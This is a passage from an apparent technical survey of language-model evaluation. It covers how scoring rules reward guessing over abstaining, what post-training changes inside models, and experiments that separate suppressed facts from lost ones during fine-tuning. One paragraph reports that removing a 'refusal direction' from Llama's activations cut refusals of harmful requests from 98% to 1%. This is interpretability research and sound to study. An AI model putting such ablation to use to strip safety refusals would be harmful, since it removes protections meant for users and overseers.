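To see the effect on the 100 questions above, suppose two models have the same knowledge and would give the same answers, but one answers every question and the other leaves the 40 most doubtful ones blank.

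| | Answers everything | Leaves 40 blank |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, blank | 52, 48, 0 | 48, 12, 40 |
| Raw accuracy | 52% | 48% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 52% | 80% |
| Right answers minus wrong ones | 4 | 36 |

The bolder model scores higher on raw accuracy, but the cautious one scores higher under the other two rules. Accuracy among attempted answers is easy to inflate, since a model that answered only the 40 safest questions would score 90%. Raw accuracy comes closest to measuring knowledge here, but only for the model that answers everything, and a few of its correct answers may be lucky guesses.

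OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and left 1% blank. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% blank. Of the questions each model attempted, the older one got 24% right and the newer one 46%. o4-mini had a small lead in correct answers overall because it guessed more. Kalai and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, became the more accurate of the two once the question included the marking scheme.

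### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common benchmarks encourage models to guess when they are unsure. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Developers choose data and training methods partly by such scores, so they tend to select models that guess.

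Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't follow from its formula; the 2026 paper gives 3.) With this penalty, the bolder model in the example scores 52 − 144 = −92 and the cautious one scores 48 − 36 = 12. The best strategy is to answer only the 40 safest questions, which scores 36 − 12 = 24.

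The 2026 paper also tests whether ordinary grading discourages caution. Each of the four commercial models answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This lowered raw accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, but it raised the score for right answers minus wrong ones by 7 to 23 points.

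This is good evidence that accuracy scores reward guessing, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason post-trained models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to preference training as another cause, because raters often prefer confident answers. OpenAI's own example also counts against a strong version of the argument, because the company released a model that leaves half of SimpleQA unanswered, even though most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Developers can reward caution directly in training. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" in reinforcement learning can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

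Moon's results are a more serious problem for the remedy, because they suggest that many models don't use the stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

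The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave each model a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The larger commercial models did abstain more as the threshold rose. But without the agreement check, all four still scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had left every question blank.

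Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. They also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and blank leaves no place for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

### What post-training changes inside the model

If post-training mainly changes how a model answers, its internal handling of facts should stay much the same. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

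Du and colleagues first looked for the places where a model processes a fact. They ran the model on a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and saved its activations. Then they ran it on a false one, that Seattle is in France, and replaced one activation at a time with the saved version. If a replacement pushed the model's verdict from false towards true, that place carried the relevant information. The maps of these places in the base and instruction-tuned Llama had correlations above 0.98. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

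The internal representation of truthfulness also changed little. The difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements gives a direction that can be used as a probe to tell them apart. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base Llama model and applied to the instruction-tuned version came within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of that version's own probe.

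Post-training evidently changed how Llama refuses harmful requests. The instruction-tuned model refused 98% of them. When Du and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from its activations, it refused 1%, but when they instead removed the direction they had found in the base model, it still refused 95%. In a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, removing that version's own refusal direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%, so a single direction doesn't always control them. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a reply, which doesn't show whether the other replies were accurate. They also didn't study refusals caused by ignorance, which may work differently.

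Some neurons in the last layer, known as entropy neurons, affect how widely the model spreads its probability without changing which token ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so the tuned models' higher confidence must have another cause, which the study did not identify.

These results suggest that post-training leaves much of a model's factual knowledge in place, but the test was easy. The model only had to judge simple statements as true or false, with four solved examples in the prompt. It did not have to recall obscure numbers, the task on which Khalil and Mourad found their largest losses.

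### How current benchmarks count a blank

SimpleQA marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a reader can separate caution from error if the tester publishes all three shares. Many report only the share of correct answers, although Kalai and colleagues note that its creators did not intend this. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) builds a penalty into its main score:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / (correct + partly correct + incorrect + abstained)

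A model that answers every question and gets half right has shown far more knowledge than one that leaves every question blank, but both can have an index of zero.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks models to state their confidence and marks them with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25. Among 15 leading models, the most accurate was not the best calibrated. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so an improvement after fine-tuning is not enough alone to tell whether the model gained knowledge or only improved its calibration.

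## Tests that tell suppressed knowledge from lost knowledge

To find out whether a fine-tuned model has suppressed a fact or lost it, researchers try to recover the fact by changing the prompt, retraining the model on something else, or looking for the fact in its activations. If they succeed with a method that could not have taught the model the fact, the model must have kept it through fine-tuning.

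The model will get some answers right by luck after the intervention, so the test needs a control, ideally a model that never learned the facts and goes through the same intervention. Any accuracy above the control's comes from stored facts. The model may have stored more facts than this, because the intervention can fail to recover some.

### A different prompt

A new prompt leaves the weights exactly as they were, so a fact that returns was certainly in them, unless the prompt gave it away. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan in which a different prompt restored abilities that a language model seemed to have lost. Kotha and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model's guess about which task it faces. We can write this idea as a sum over the tasks that a prompt might be setting:

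p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, task)

A hypothetical prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word. The base model continues the list 90% of the time, and 80% of those continuations are correct, so it scores 72%. After fine-tuning on requests, the model continues the list only 10% of the time and otherwise comments on it. Its score falls to 8%, even though 80% of its continuations are still correct. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data could restore the score to 72%.

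A tester can also narrow the range of answers. Palit and colleagues pretrained a small model on invented biographies in which one group's cities, employers and other details all came from one half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the other half. At the worst point, the model recalled only 12% of the first group's facts, but for 86% of them the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. Restricting the ranking to one half reveals only one bit about each fact, far too little to pick the right city from those that remain.

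### Retraining on other people's facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge remains intact. They pretrained a model on five varied biographies of each of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about people from this group until it answered nearly all of them correctly. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, when the model had seen only about 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

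To find out whether the old facts had survived, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. The copy from the end of training, after 25 passes through the new questions, still scored 96%. The retraining contained nothing about where the tested people were born or worked, and always guessing the most common answers would score under 3%.

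The 10% is the average probability of the right answer's first token, while the 96% is the share of complete answers that were exactly right. This difference in measures doesn't explain the gap, because only about 11% of complete answers were exactly right at the end of training, before any recovery.

The test shows that the model still linked people to their facts, but not that it still had the skill of answering questions about them. One pass through half of the old questions covers at least 150,000, about 20 times as many as the model saw during the collapse. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such training can teach a model to answer questions from biographies even if it has never done so before. Zheng and colleagues' model may therefore have lost the skill completely and learned it again.

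They saw a similar pattern in a full-sized model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which they trained on eight tasks in turn. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered while the model was learning a later one. This is weaker evidence because real tasks overlap, so learning a later task may help with an earlier one. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a cleaner case in small networks that evaluate logical clauses. After researchers erased a clause, training on unrelated clauses could bring it back.

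Zheng and colleagues also looked for a way to prevent the collapse. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the old questions had, and they concluded that these steps were undoing that learning. Later steps moved the lowest layers in very different directions. When they froze the input embeddings and the seven lowest layers, and stopped training once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, final accuracy on the old questions was 44% instead of 11%. The best of four established methods that also keep no old data reached 23%, with similar accuracy on the new questions.

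The model evidently could have learned the new facts without losing so much. But 44% would be a poor estimate of what it stored, since retraining brought out more than twice as much. Mixing a fifth of the old questions into the new training data worked better, raising the score to 77%. Even if that score includes the repeated questions and the model got all of them right, it must have answered about 71% of the others correctly.

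### A small change on top of an old ability

An ability such as counting doesn't divide neatly into separate facts, so researchers can't easily retrain a model on one half and test it on the other. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) instead looked for the old ability inside the model and measured how fast it returned.

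They pretrained a model with about 3 million parameters on several tasks, one of which was to count how often a given letter occurred in the last 40 positions of a string. In one version, the letter was "a" in 99.9% of the counting problems and "b" in the rest. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's as before and adding one. It seems to have done so, because it failed on strings without this pattern. After fine-tuning, it usually gave a wrong answer when asked for the number of a's.

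Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an ability that remains intact. To remove it, they identified the neurons that most hindered counting a's and set them to zero. When the model had been fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. Choosing the neurons requires the right answers, but deleting so few could hardly create a counting mechanism that wasn't already there.

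The experiment was favourable to wrappers, because the fine-tuning task rewarded the model for continuing to count a's. Training on most new facts does not reward a model for preserving old ones. The researchers' definition of a capability also makes it easier to find that one has survived. They say a model has a capability if a linear probe can read the right output from one of its layers, so a model that computes a count but never uses it still qualifies as able to count.

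### Fast relearning needs a control

Jain and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned model to count a's. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of problems about b. When those problems had been rare, accuracy had fallen most, and recovery took about 3,000 steps. A control model that had learned to count b's in pretraining needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. The fine-tuned model's advantage over the control was therefore smallest when the ability's survival was most in doubt.

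They repeated the test on 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories. Fine-tuning discouraged plot twists, and retraining used only stories with twists. The control model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table shows the percentage of the models' stories that another language model judged to have a twist, after different numbers of retraining steps.

| Earlier training | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
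|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with some stories wrongly labelled as having a twist | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, with the label for foreshadowing changed to "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps, the control wrote as many twists as the fine-tuned models. Retraining only the fine-tuned models for that long therefore couldn't have shown that the ability had survived, because the same training could have taught it from scratch. The evidence that it survived is in the earlier columns, and it is noisy. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. But all six fine-tuned models, including three with a different learning rate, wrote more twists than the control after 30 steps. The control also never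 predicted stories with twists as well as they did.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on strings from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. Each rule replaced a symbol with two lower-level ones, and every symbol had six interchangeable rules. They fine-tuned the model on strings that used only three of the six until it almost stopped using the other three, then retrained it on the full grammar. As a control, they trained an identical network from scratch.

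At the upper three levels, the model relearned the missing rules faster than the control learned them, as long as a probe could still detect the rules. After much longer fine-tuning, when the probe failed, this advantage remained only at the top level. But at the lowest level, the model relearned the rules more slowly than the control from the start, even while the probe could detect them. The control needed very few steps to learn these simple rules, whereas the fine-tuned model first had to undo their suppression. At every level, relearning also slowed before the probe's accuracy fell. These results come from a single run, but they show how a rule that is still stored can take longer to relearn than a new one takes to learn.

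A fair comparison for facts would be to retrain a model on facts it once learned but no longer outputs, and on equally difficult facts it never learned. If it learns the first set faster, some trace of those facts probably remained.

### Reading the information from inside

Probes don't require changing the model, but as described earlier, a probe may learn the answer itself. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues trained their probe to identify a symbol from the model's activations, using only strings made with the three rules kept in fine-tuning. They then tested it on strings in which one of the missing rules had replaced that symbol. The probe had never seen those rules, so it could succeed only if the model still represented them in the same way as the others.

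They also tested whether the model could use this information. In some test strings, the earlier part was generated with the missing rules and the last token with the kept ones. Predicting that token well required understanding the missing rules, and the model's predictions stayed close to the best possible long after those rules had vanished from its own output. This is better evidence of a working ability than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the information.

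Jain and colleagues compared their probes' accuracy with upper and lower limits from other models. For the stories, the upper limit came from a probe on a model pretrained with twists, and showed the accuracy to expect if nothing had been lost. The lower limit came from a probe on the control, and showed the accuracy to expect without the ability. Probes on the fine-tuned models came close to the upper limit at the lower learning rate, and somewhat less close at the higher one. However, these probes only detected whether a story contained a twist. A model could still recognise twists but have become worse at inventing them, so the faster retraining is more direct evidence about the ability to write them.

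### Knowledge times access

Zheng and colleagues summarise their view in an equation: "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge". By task alignment they mean the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. The distinction is useful, but the plus sign is misleading. If the two added up, a model that knew every fact but couldn't answer questions would get credit for its knowledge, and one that answered fluently but knew nothing would get credit for its fluency. On a test of recall, both would score about zero. Apart from lucky guesses, the score is a product:

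score = (share of facts stored) × (share of stored facts that the model states)

At the end of Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model stated about 11% of the old facts, and retraining recovered 96%. If the model stored only that 96%, it was stating about 12% of what it stored. The next table shows how much difference it makes if the model also stored the other 4%.

| | Stores 100% of the facts | Stores 96% of the facts |
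|---|---|---|
| States everything it stores | 100% | 96% |
| States 12% of what it stores | 12% | 11.5% |

Losing 4% of its facts lowers a model's test score by 4 points if the model can state everything it stores, but by only about half a point if it can state just 12% of what it stores. A test score is therefore a very poor measure of lost knowledge while suppression is severe. If the model later becomes able to state more of what it stores, losses from much earlier may become visible for the first time.

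The two shares also depend on each other. Kaplan and colleagues found that models stop stating their less secure facts before the others. If a model states 90% of its well-known facts and 10% of its obscure ones, erasing 100 well-known facts would remove 90 right answers, while erasing 100 obscure ones would remove 10. An estimate based on the average access rate across all facts would be too low for the first loss and too high for the second.

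### When the answer does not come back

A failed recovery doesn't prove that a fact is gone, since another method might still find it. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had memorised the one biography it saw of each person, but training it on questions about some people brought out few of the facts about others. The same kind of training did recover the facts in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

Jain and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with models whose weights they had compiled from a program for counting a's. A little retraining restored the ability to count after fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, but not after fine-tuning at a rate ten times higher. They concluded that fine-tuning at the higher rate had damaged the ability itself. That is plausible, but in the failed attempt they retrained at a hundredth of the rate used for fine-tuning, which may have been too low to undo the change.

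Evidence of loss is stronger when a method that used to recover the facts in the same model stops working. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the same retraining recovered nearly 100% of the facts early on and 96% at the end, so the model may have lost up to 4% of them. But those facts could instead have become harder to recover, as the missing rules did in Luo and colleagues' model.

*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a way to tell the two apart automatically during training. If a model's average activations on an old task move by more than a fixed threshold, the method classifies the forgetting as true. If they move less but the model no longer starts its answers correctly, it classifies the forgetting as spurious. Wang reports 86 to 91% accuracy, but how far activations move is a doubtful measure of lost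 knowledge. In Palit and colleagues' model, the activations for a whole group of old facts moved together, while the differences between individual facts changed much less. Wang's method could misclassify such a shift as true forgetting.

Khalil and Mourad's prompts didn't show whether instruction tuning had suppressed or erased the lake areas that Gemma 3 no longer stated. An evaluator could fine-tune the tuned model on the areas of some lakes and test it on others, including lakes whose areas the base model didn't know as a control. If the model then stated most of the areas that the base model knew and few of the rest, instruction tuning had mainly suppressed the missing areas. If its score hardly rose, we still wouldn't know whether they had been erased.

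## How fine-tuning hides facts first and erodes them later

The tests in the last section show whether a fact has survived at one point in training. Researchers who follow a model through the whole of fine-tuning have found that it tends to first stop stating many old facts that are still in its weights, and then lose the facts themselves later. A score therefore depends partly on when fine-tuning stopped. Palit and colleagues studied this sequence in models that learn new facts, and Luo and colleagues studied it in models that continue training on a narrower kind of text.

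### A collapse that partly reverses

The last section described a small model that Palit and colleagues trained on invented biographies. It had learned about two groups of 2,000 people each, and each group's answers came from a different half of the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people without showing it the earlier people again.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly. When the new answers came only from the second group's half, recall of that group was mostly unaffected at first, but recall of the first group fell sharply, partly recovered and then slowly declined. In a version of the model with feed-forward layers, recall of the first group fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and later fell to 75%. The new data contained nothing about the first group, so the facts that returned must have been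 in the weights throughout.

### How learning one fact moves all the others

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified memory, much like the one that Kaplan and colleagues used for interference between similar names. Each fact i has a key:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The vector μ is the same for all facts and represents the wording that questions of one kind share, such as "The hometown of … is". The vector eᵢ is specific to one person, and α sets the size of the shared part. These vectors have length one, and the eᵢ are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two keys overlap by about α.

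A matrix W turns a key into a hidden state, h = Wk, from which the model calculates a score for every possible answer. For a new fact b, let δ_b be the direction in which moving the hidden state would make the prediction worse. A training step moves the new fact's state the opposite way. But W also produces the state of every old fact a, which moves too:

change in h_a = −η × (k_b · k_a) × δ_b ≈ −η α δ_b

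Here η is the learning rate. When the model trains on many new facts, their average error δ̄ replaces δ_b, and the change becomes −ηαδ̄. This change is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together.

In this experiment, the new answers all lie in one half, but the model's predictions about the new people are initially spread over both. Training on each new fact therefore shifts probability towards the same half, and the average error stays large. If the new answers came from both halves, the errors would point in different directions and mostly cancel.

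This hides a fact without erasing it. Suppose an old person comes from Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 10, Denver 6 and Leeds 3. Only Leeds is in the half that contains the new answers. If the shift adds 8 to every score in that half, Leeds rises to 11 and the model gives it as the answer. But Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes Boston from the other old answers.

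### Why normalisation reverses the shift

The shared part of the errors takes effect much sooner than the part specific to each fact. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the average error moves every state with a weight of 0.5, while each fact's own error adds to that fact's state with a weight of only 1/128. The model therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns which answer belongs to which person.

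Before calculating the scores, a language model rescales each hidden state to a fixed length (normalisation). Suppose the part of a state specific to one fact has length σ and the shift, at right angles to it, has length s. After rescaling, the length of the fact-specific part is σ/√(s² + σ²) of the state's total length. With σ = 1 and s = 2 this is 0.45, so a large shift greatly shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another.

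At first, this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shift gets in the way and training reduces it. In the equation that Palit and colleagues derive,

speed of the shift = c × (σ γ_shared − s γ_specific)

c is always positive. The quantity γ_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and γ_specific measures the same for the specific parts. The shared direction can only pick the right half, so γ_shared soon falls to about zero. γ_specific starts out negative, which makes the shift grow, and turns positive as the model learns the new facts, which makes it shrink. When the researchers took normalisation out of the simplified memory, the old facts collapsed and never came back.

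The equation also implies that the lowest point should depend on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on the number of steps. In the small language model, changing the learning rate and the number of examples per step moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With fewer new people, though, the lowest point came after the model had learned a larger share of the facts about them.

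Recovery is incomplete, partly because the force that reverses the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear. Each new fact also slightly moves the old facts whose personal keys resemble its own, and nothing reverses these small movements, so they add up to erosion. When the simplified memory answered an old question wrongly, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

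### Removing the shift from trained models

If the shared shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the answer scores across the old facts and subtracted it from each fact's scores. In the model with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%, and only the slow decline remained.

They then tested OLMo 2, an open language model with 1 billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model produced before fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it on two kinds of new facts in separate runs. One set was about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages. The other was about real products whose manufacturers were new to the model.

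Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% in the first 30 steps, then fell. For every fact it gained, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but had continued the sentence with something that wasn't an answer. The rise is a small, clear case of fine-tuning improving access to stored facts.

To test the cause, the researchers split the change fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into a sum of simpler changes, each along a single direction. They removed the largest of these from every matrix in the model's layers and, as a control, removed a random single-direction change of the same size.

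| New facts | Step | Old facts stated | With the largest direction removed | With a random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

OLMo's measured recall of the old facts was 93% after about 30 steps of fine-tuning on the invented people, 28% after 80 and 38% after 400. At step 80, removing one direction restored 49 of the 59 percentage points lost since fine-tuning began. At step 400, it restored 32 of 49. The smaller share is consistent with erosion but isn't a precise measure of it, because in the smaller models the largest direction matched the shift less closely as training went on.

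Removing part of an update did more than return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The edit lowered recall of the new facts, which at step 400 fell from 90% to 40% for the people and from 100% to 66% for the products. The researchers therefore compared each edited model with an unedited checkpoint from the same run that recalled the same share of new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. When both recalled 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%.

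Recall never recovered by itself in the run with real products. Palit and colleagues attribute this to hints in the products' names, since a car model's name can suggest its maker. The shared direction keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so training creates no pressure to remove it. If they are right, old facts may stay hidden in ordinary fine-tuning, because real training data contain many such regularities. But the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and the test covered only one pretrained model.

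### Forgetting the rules of a grammar

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their model on strings that used only half the rules of an artificial grammar. The missing rules disappeared from its output long before a probe stopped detecting them. The researchers also worked out how the timing of each loss depends on the learning rate.

They used Adam, a common training method that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whether the gradient is large or small. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

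D/η with consistent steps

(D/η)² with random steps

The researchers trained at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The curves showing how the missing rules disappeared from the output coincided when plotted against ηt, the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps, while those showing the loss of the rules' internal representations coincided when plotted against η²t. Consistent pressure from the data therefore seems to suppress the behaviour, and random variation between batches of training examples seems to slowly wear down the representations.

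Under this relation, a learning rate ten times lower makes the change in behaviour take 10 times as many steps and the loss of representations 100 times as many. If, at some learning rate, the behaviour disappears after 100 steps and the representations fail after 100,000, then at a tenth of that rate these would take 1,000 and 10 million steps. Even when the tester trains ten times longer to get the same change in behaviour, the random drift is √10/10, or about 32%, of what it was.

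Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression then levelled off, but the representations deteriorated just as before, so continued suppression did not destroy them. In the other, the researchers pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values at every step. A strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run, but the missing rules vanished from the output just as quickly. Pulling the weights towards zero instead, a common practice called weight decay, could make the representations fail sooner.

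Prompting didn't bring the suppressed behaviour back. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a string written partly with the missing rules and let it continue. Its continuation usually fitted the first half, so it could still interpret those rules, but it almost never used them in what it wrote. An evaluator who relied on examples in the prompt would have concluded that the rules were gone.

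### From two languages to one

To see if the same order appears in real text, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched randomly between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. Its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps, as measured by how well they distinguished a normal sentence from one with its words shuffled.

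The researchers also took copies of the model from different points in fine-tuning and trained them on both languages again. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onwards took nearly as long as a model pretrained only on English took to learn it. By step 1,000, the model had been fine-tuned on about 33 million tokens of English, or 1% of the number used in pretraining, so even the slower stage of forgetting did not take very long. In the artificial grammar, the two stages were orders of magnitude further apart.

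Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did English paired with Turkish. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen's 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter programming models to use one style of formatting, they saw the two stages only in some cases. They didn't vary the learning rate in the language experiments, so their evidence for the squared relation comes from the grammar.

### Side effect or target

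Both teams found a fast loss of output followed by a slower loss of stored knowledge. They differ on whether further training can reverse the fast loss, probably because their training data differ. Palit and colleagues trained on new facts about other people or products, which don't contradict anything the model knows. The model stops producing the old facts as a side effect, and training can restore them once the shift stops being useful. Luo and colleagues trained on text from which some rules were missing, so a model that still expected those rules would predict the text worse. More training on such text is unlikely to restore them.

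The teams also give different causes for the slow erosion of facts. Palit and colleagues attribute it to errors on individual new facts, so it should nearly stop once the model has learned them. Luo and colleagues attribute it to random variation in the updates, so it should continue for as long as training does. Both causes could operate in the same model. Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, but they didn't test its effect on the erosion, so we don't know if the erosion follows the squared relation.

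### Longer pretraining and larger steps

Much of the research on reducing forgetting measures only a model's outputs. These measurements can show which methods keep scores high, but not whether those methods prevent suppression or erosion.

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo from different points in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining and explain that the weights become more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. In such a case, a tester who compared only the fine-tuned models would rank the two base models in the wrong order.

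Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the cause is more the learning rate in pretraining than the number of tokens. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end. At a high rate, training overshoots any solution where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss. As the rate falls, the model can settle into such a "sharp" solution, and fine-tuning then disturbs the model more. The researchers estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

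Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The model's sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell and then rose steeply, and the damage from fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation.

They also fine-tuned four base models of about 1 billion parameters on conversations at different learning rates, and compared the runs at the same training loss. The models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six general benchmarks, and their activations had moved further from those of the base model. A step twice as large moves the activations about twice as far but reduces the loss by less than twice as much, so larger steps move the activations further for the same reduction in loss. Neither the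 benchmark scores nor the change in activations shows whether the models lost facts.

A low learning rate can also leave the model with less of the new material. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, therefore vary the rate during training. They prove, for a simpler training method than the one they use, that the damage from one small step is at most roughly proportional to

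learning rate × √(current training loss)

So they divide the learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, and cap the result at a fixed maximum. An average of 4 halves the base rate, and an average of 0.25 doubles it if the cap allows. The model takes its smallest steps at the start, when the material is least familiar.

They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors. Qwen 3 has 4 billion parameters and was already instruction-tuned, and Llama 3 has 8 billion. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors and the percentage-point change in MMLU score.

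| Training | Qwen 3: authors | Qwen 3: MMLU | Llama 3: authors | Llama 3: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 | 83.3% | −3.6 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | 69.5% | +0.9 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | 82.0% | −3.8 |
| Rate adapted to the loss | 83.3% | −0.8 | 84.3% | −2.6 |

Qwen learned about the authors equally well whether it lost 19.6 points on MMLU or 0.8, so most of the damage from standard fine-tuning was unnecessary. For Llama, the adaptive rate saved only one point on MMLU. Prashant and colleagues report that their method reduces forgetting by 93% on average, but one of the four benchmarks in that average tests instruction following. That benchmark accounts for 60% of the points Llama lost in this experiment with standard fine-tuning, so the 93% doesn't measure how much knowledge was saved. They didn't test whether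 the models still stored the lost answers.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on answers it has just written, causes less forgetting. This is plausible because the model already assigns fairly high probability to its own answers, so making them more likely should require smaller changes than learning to copy unfamiliar text. Self-distillation, which kept Kaplan and colleagues' models close to their earlier predictions, may protect old facts for a similar reason.

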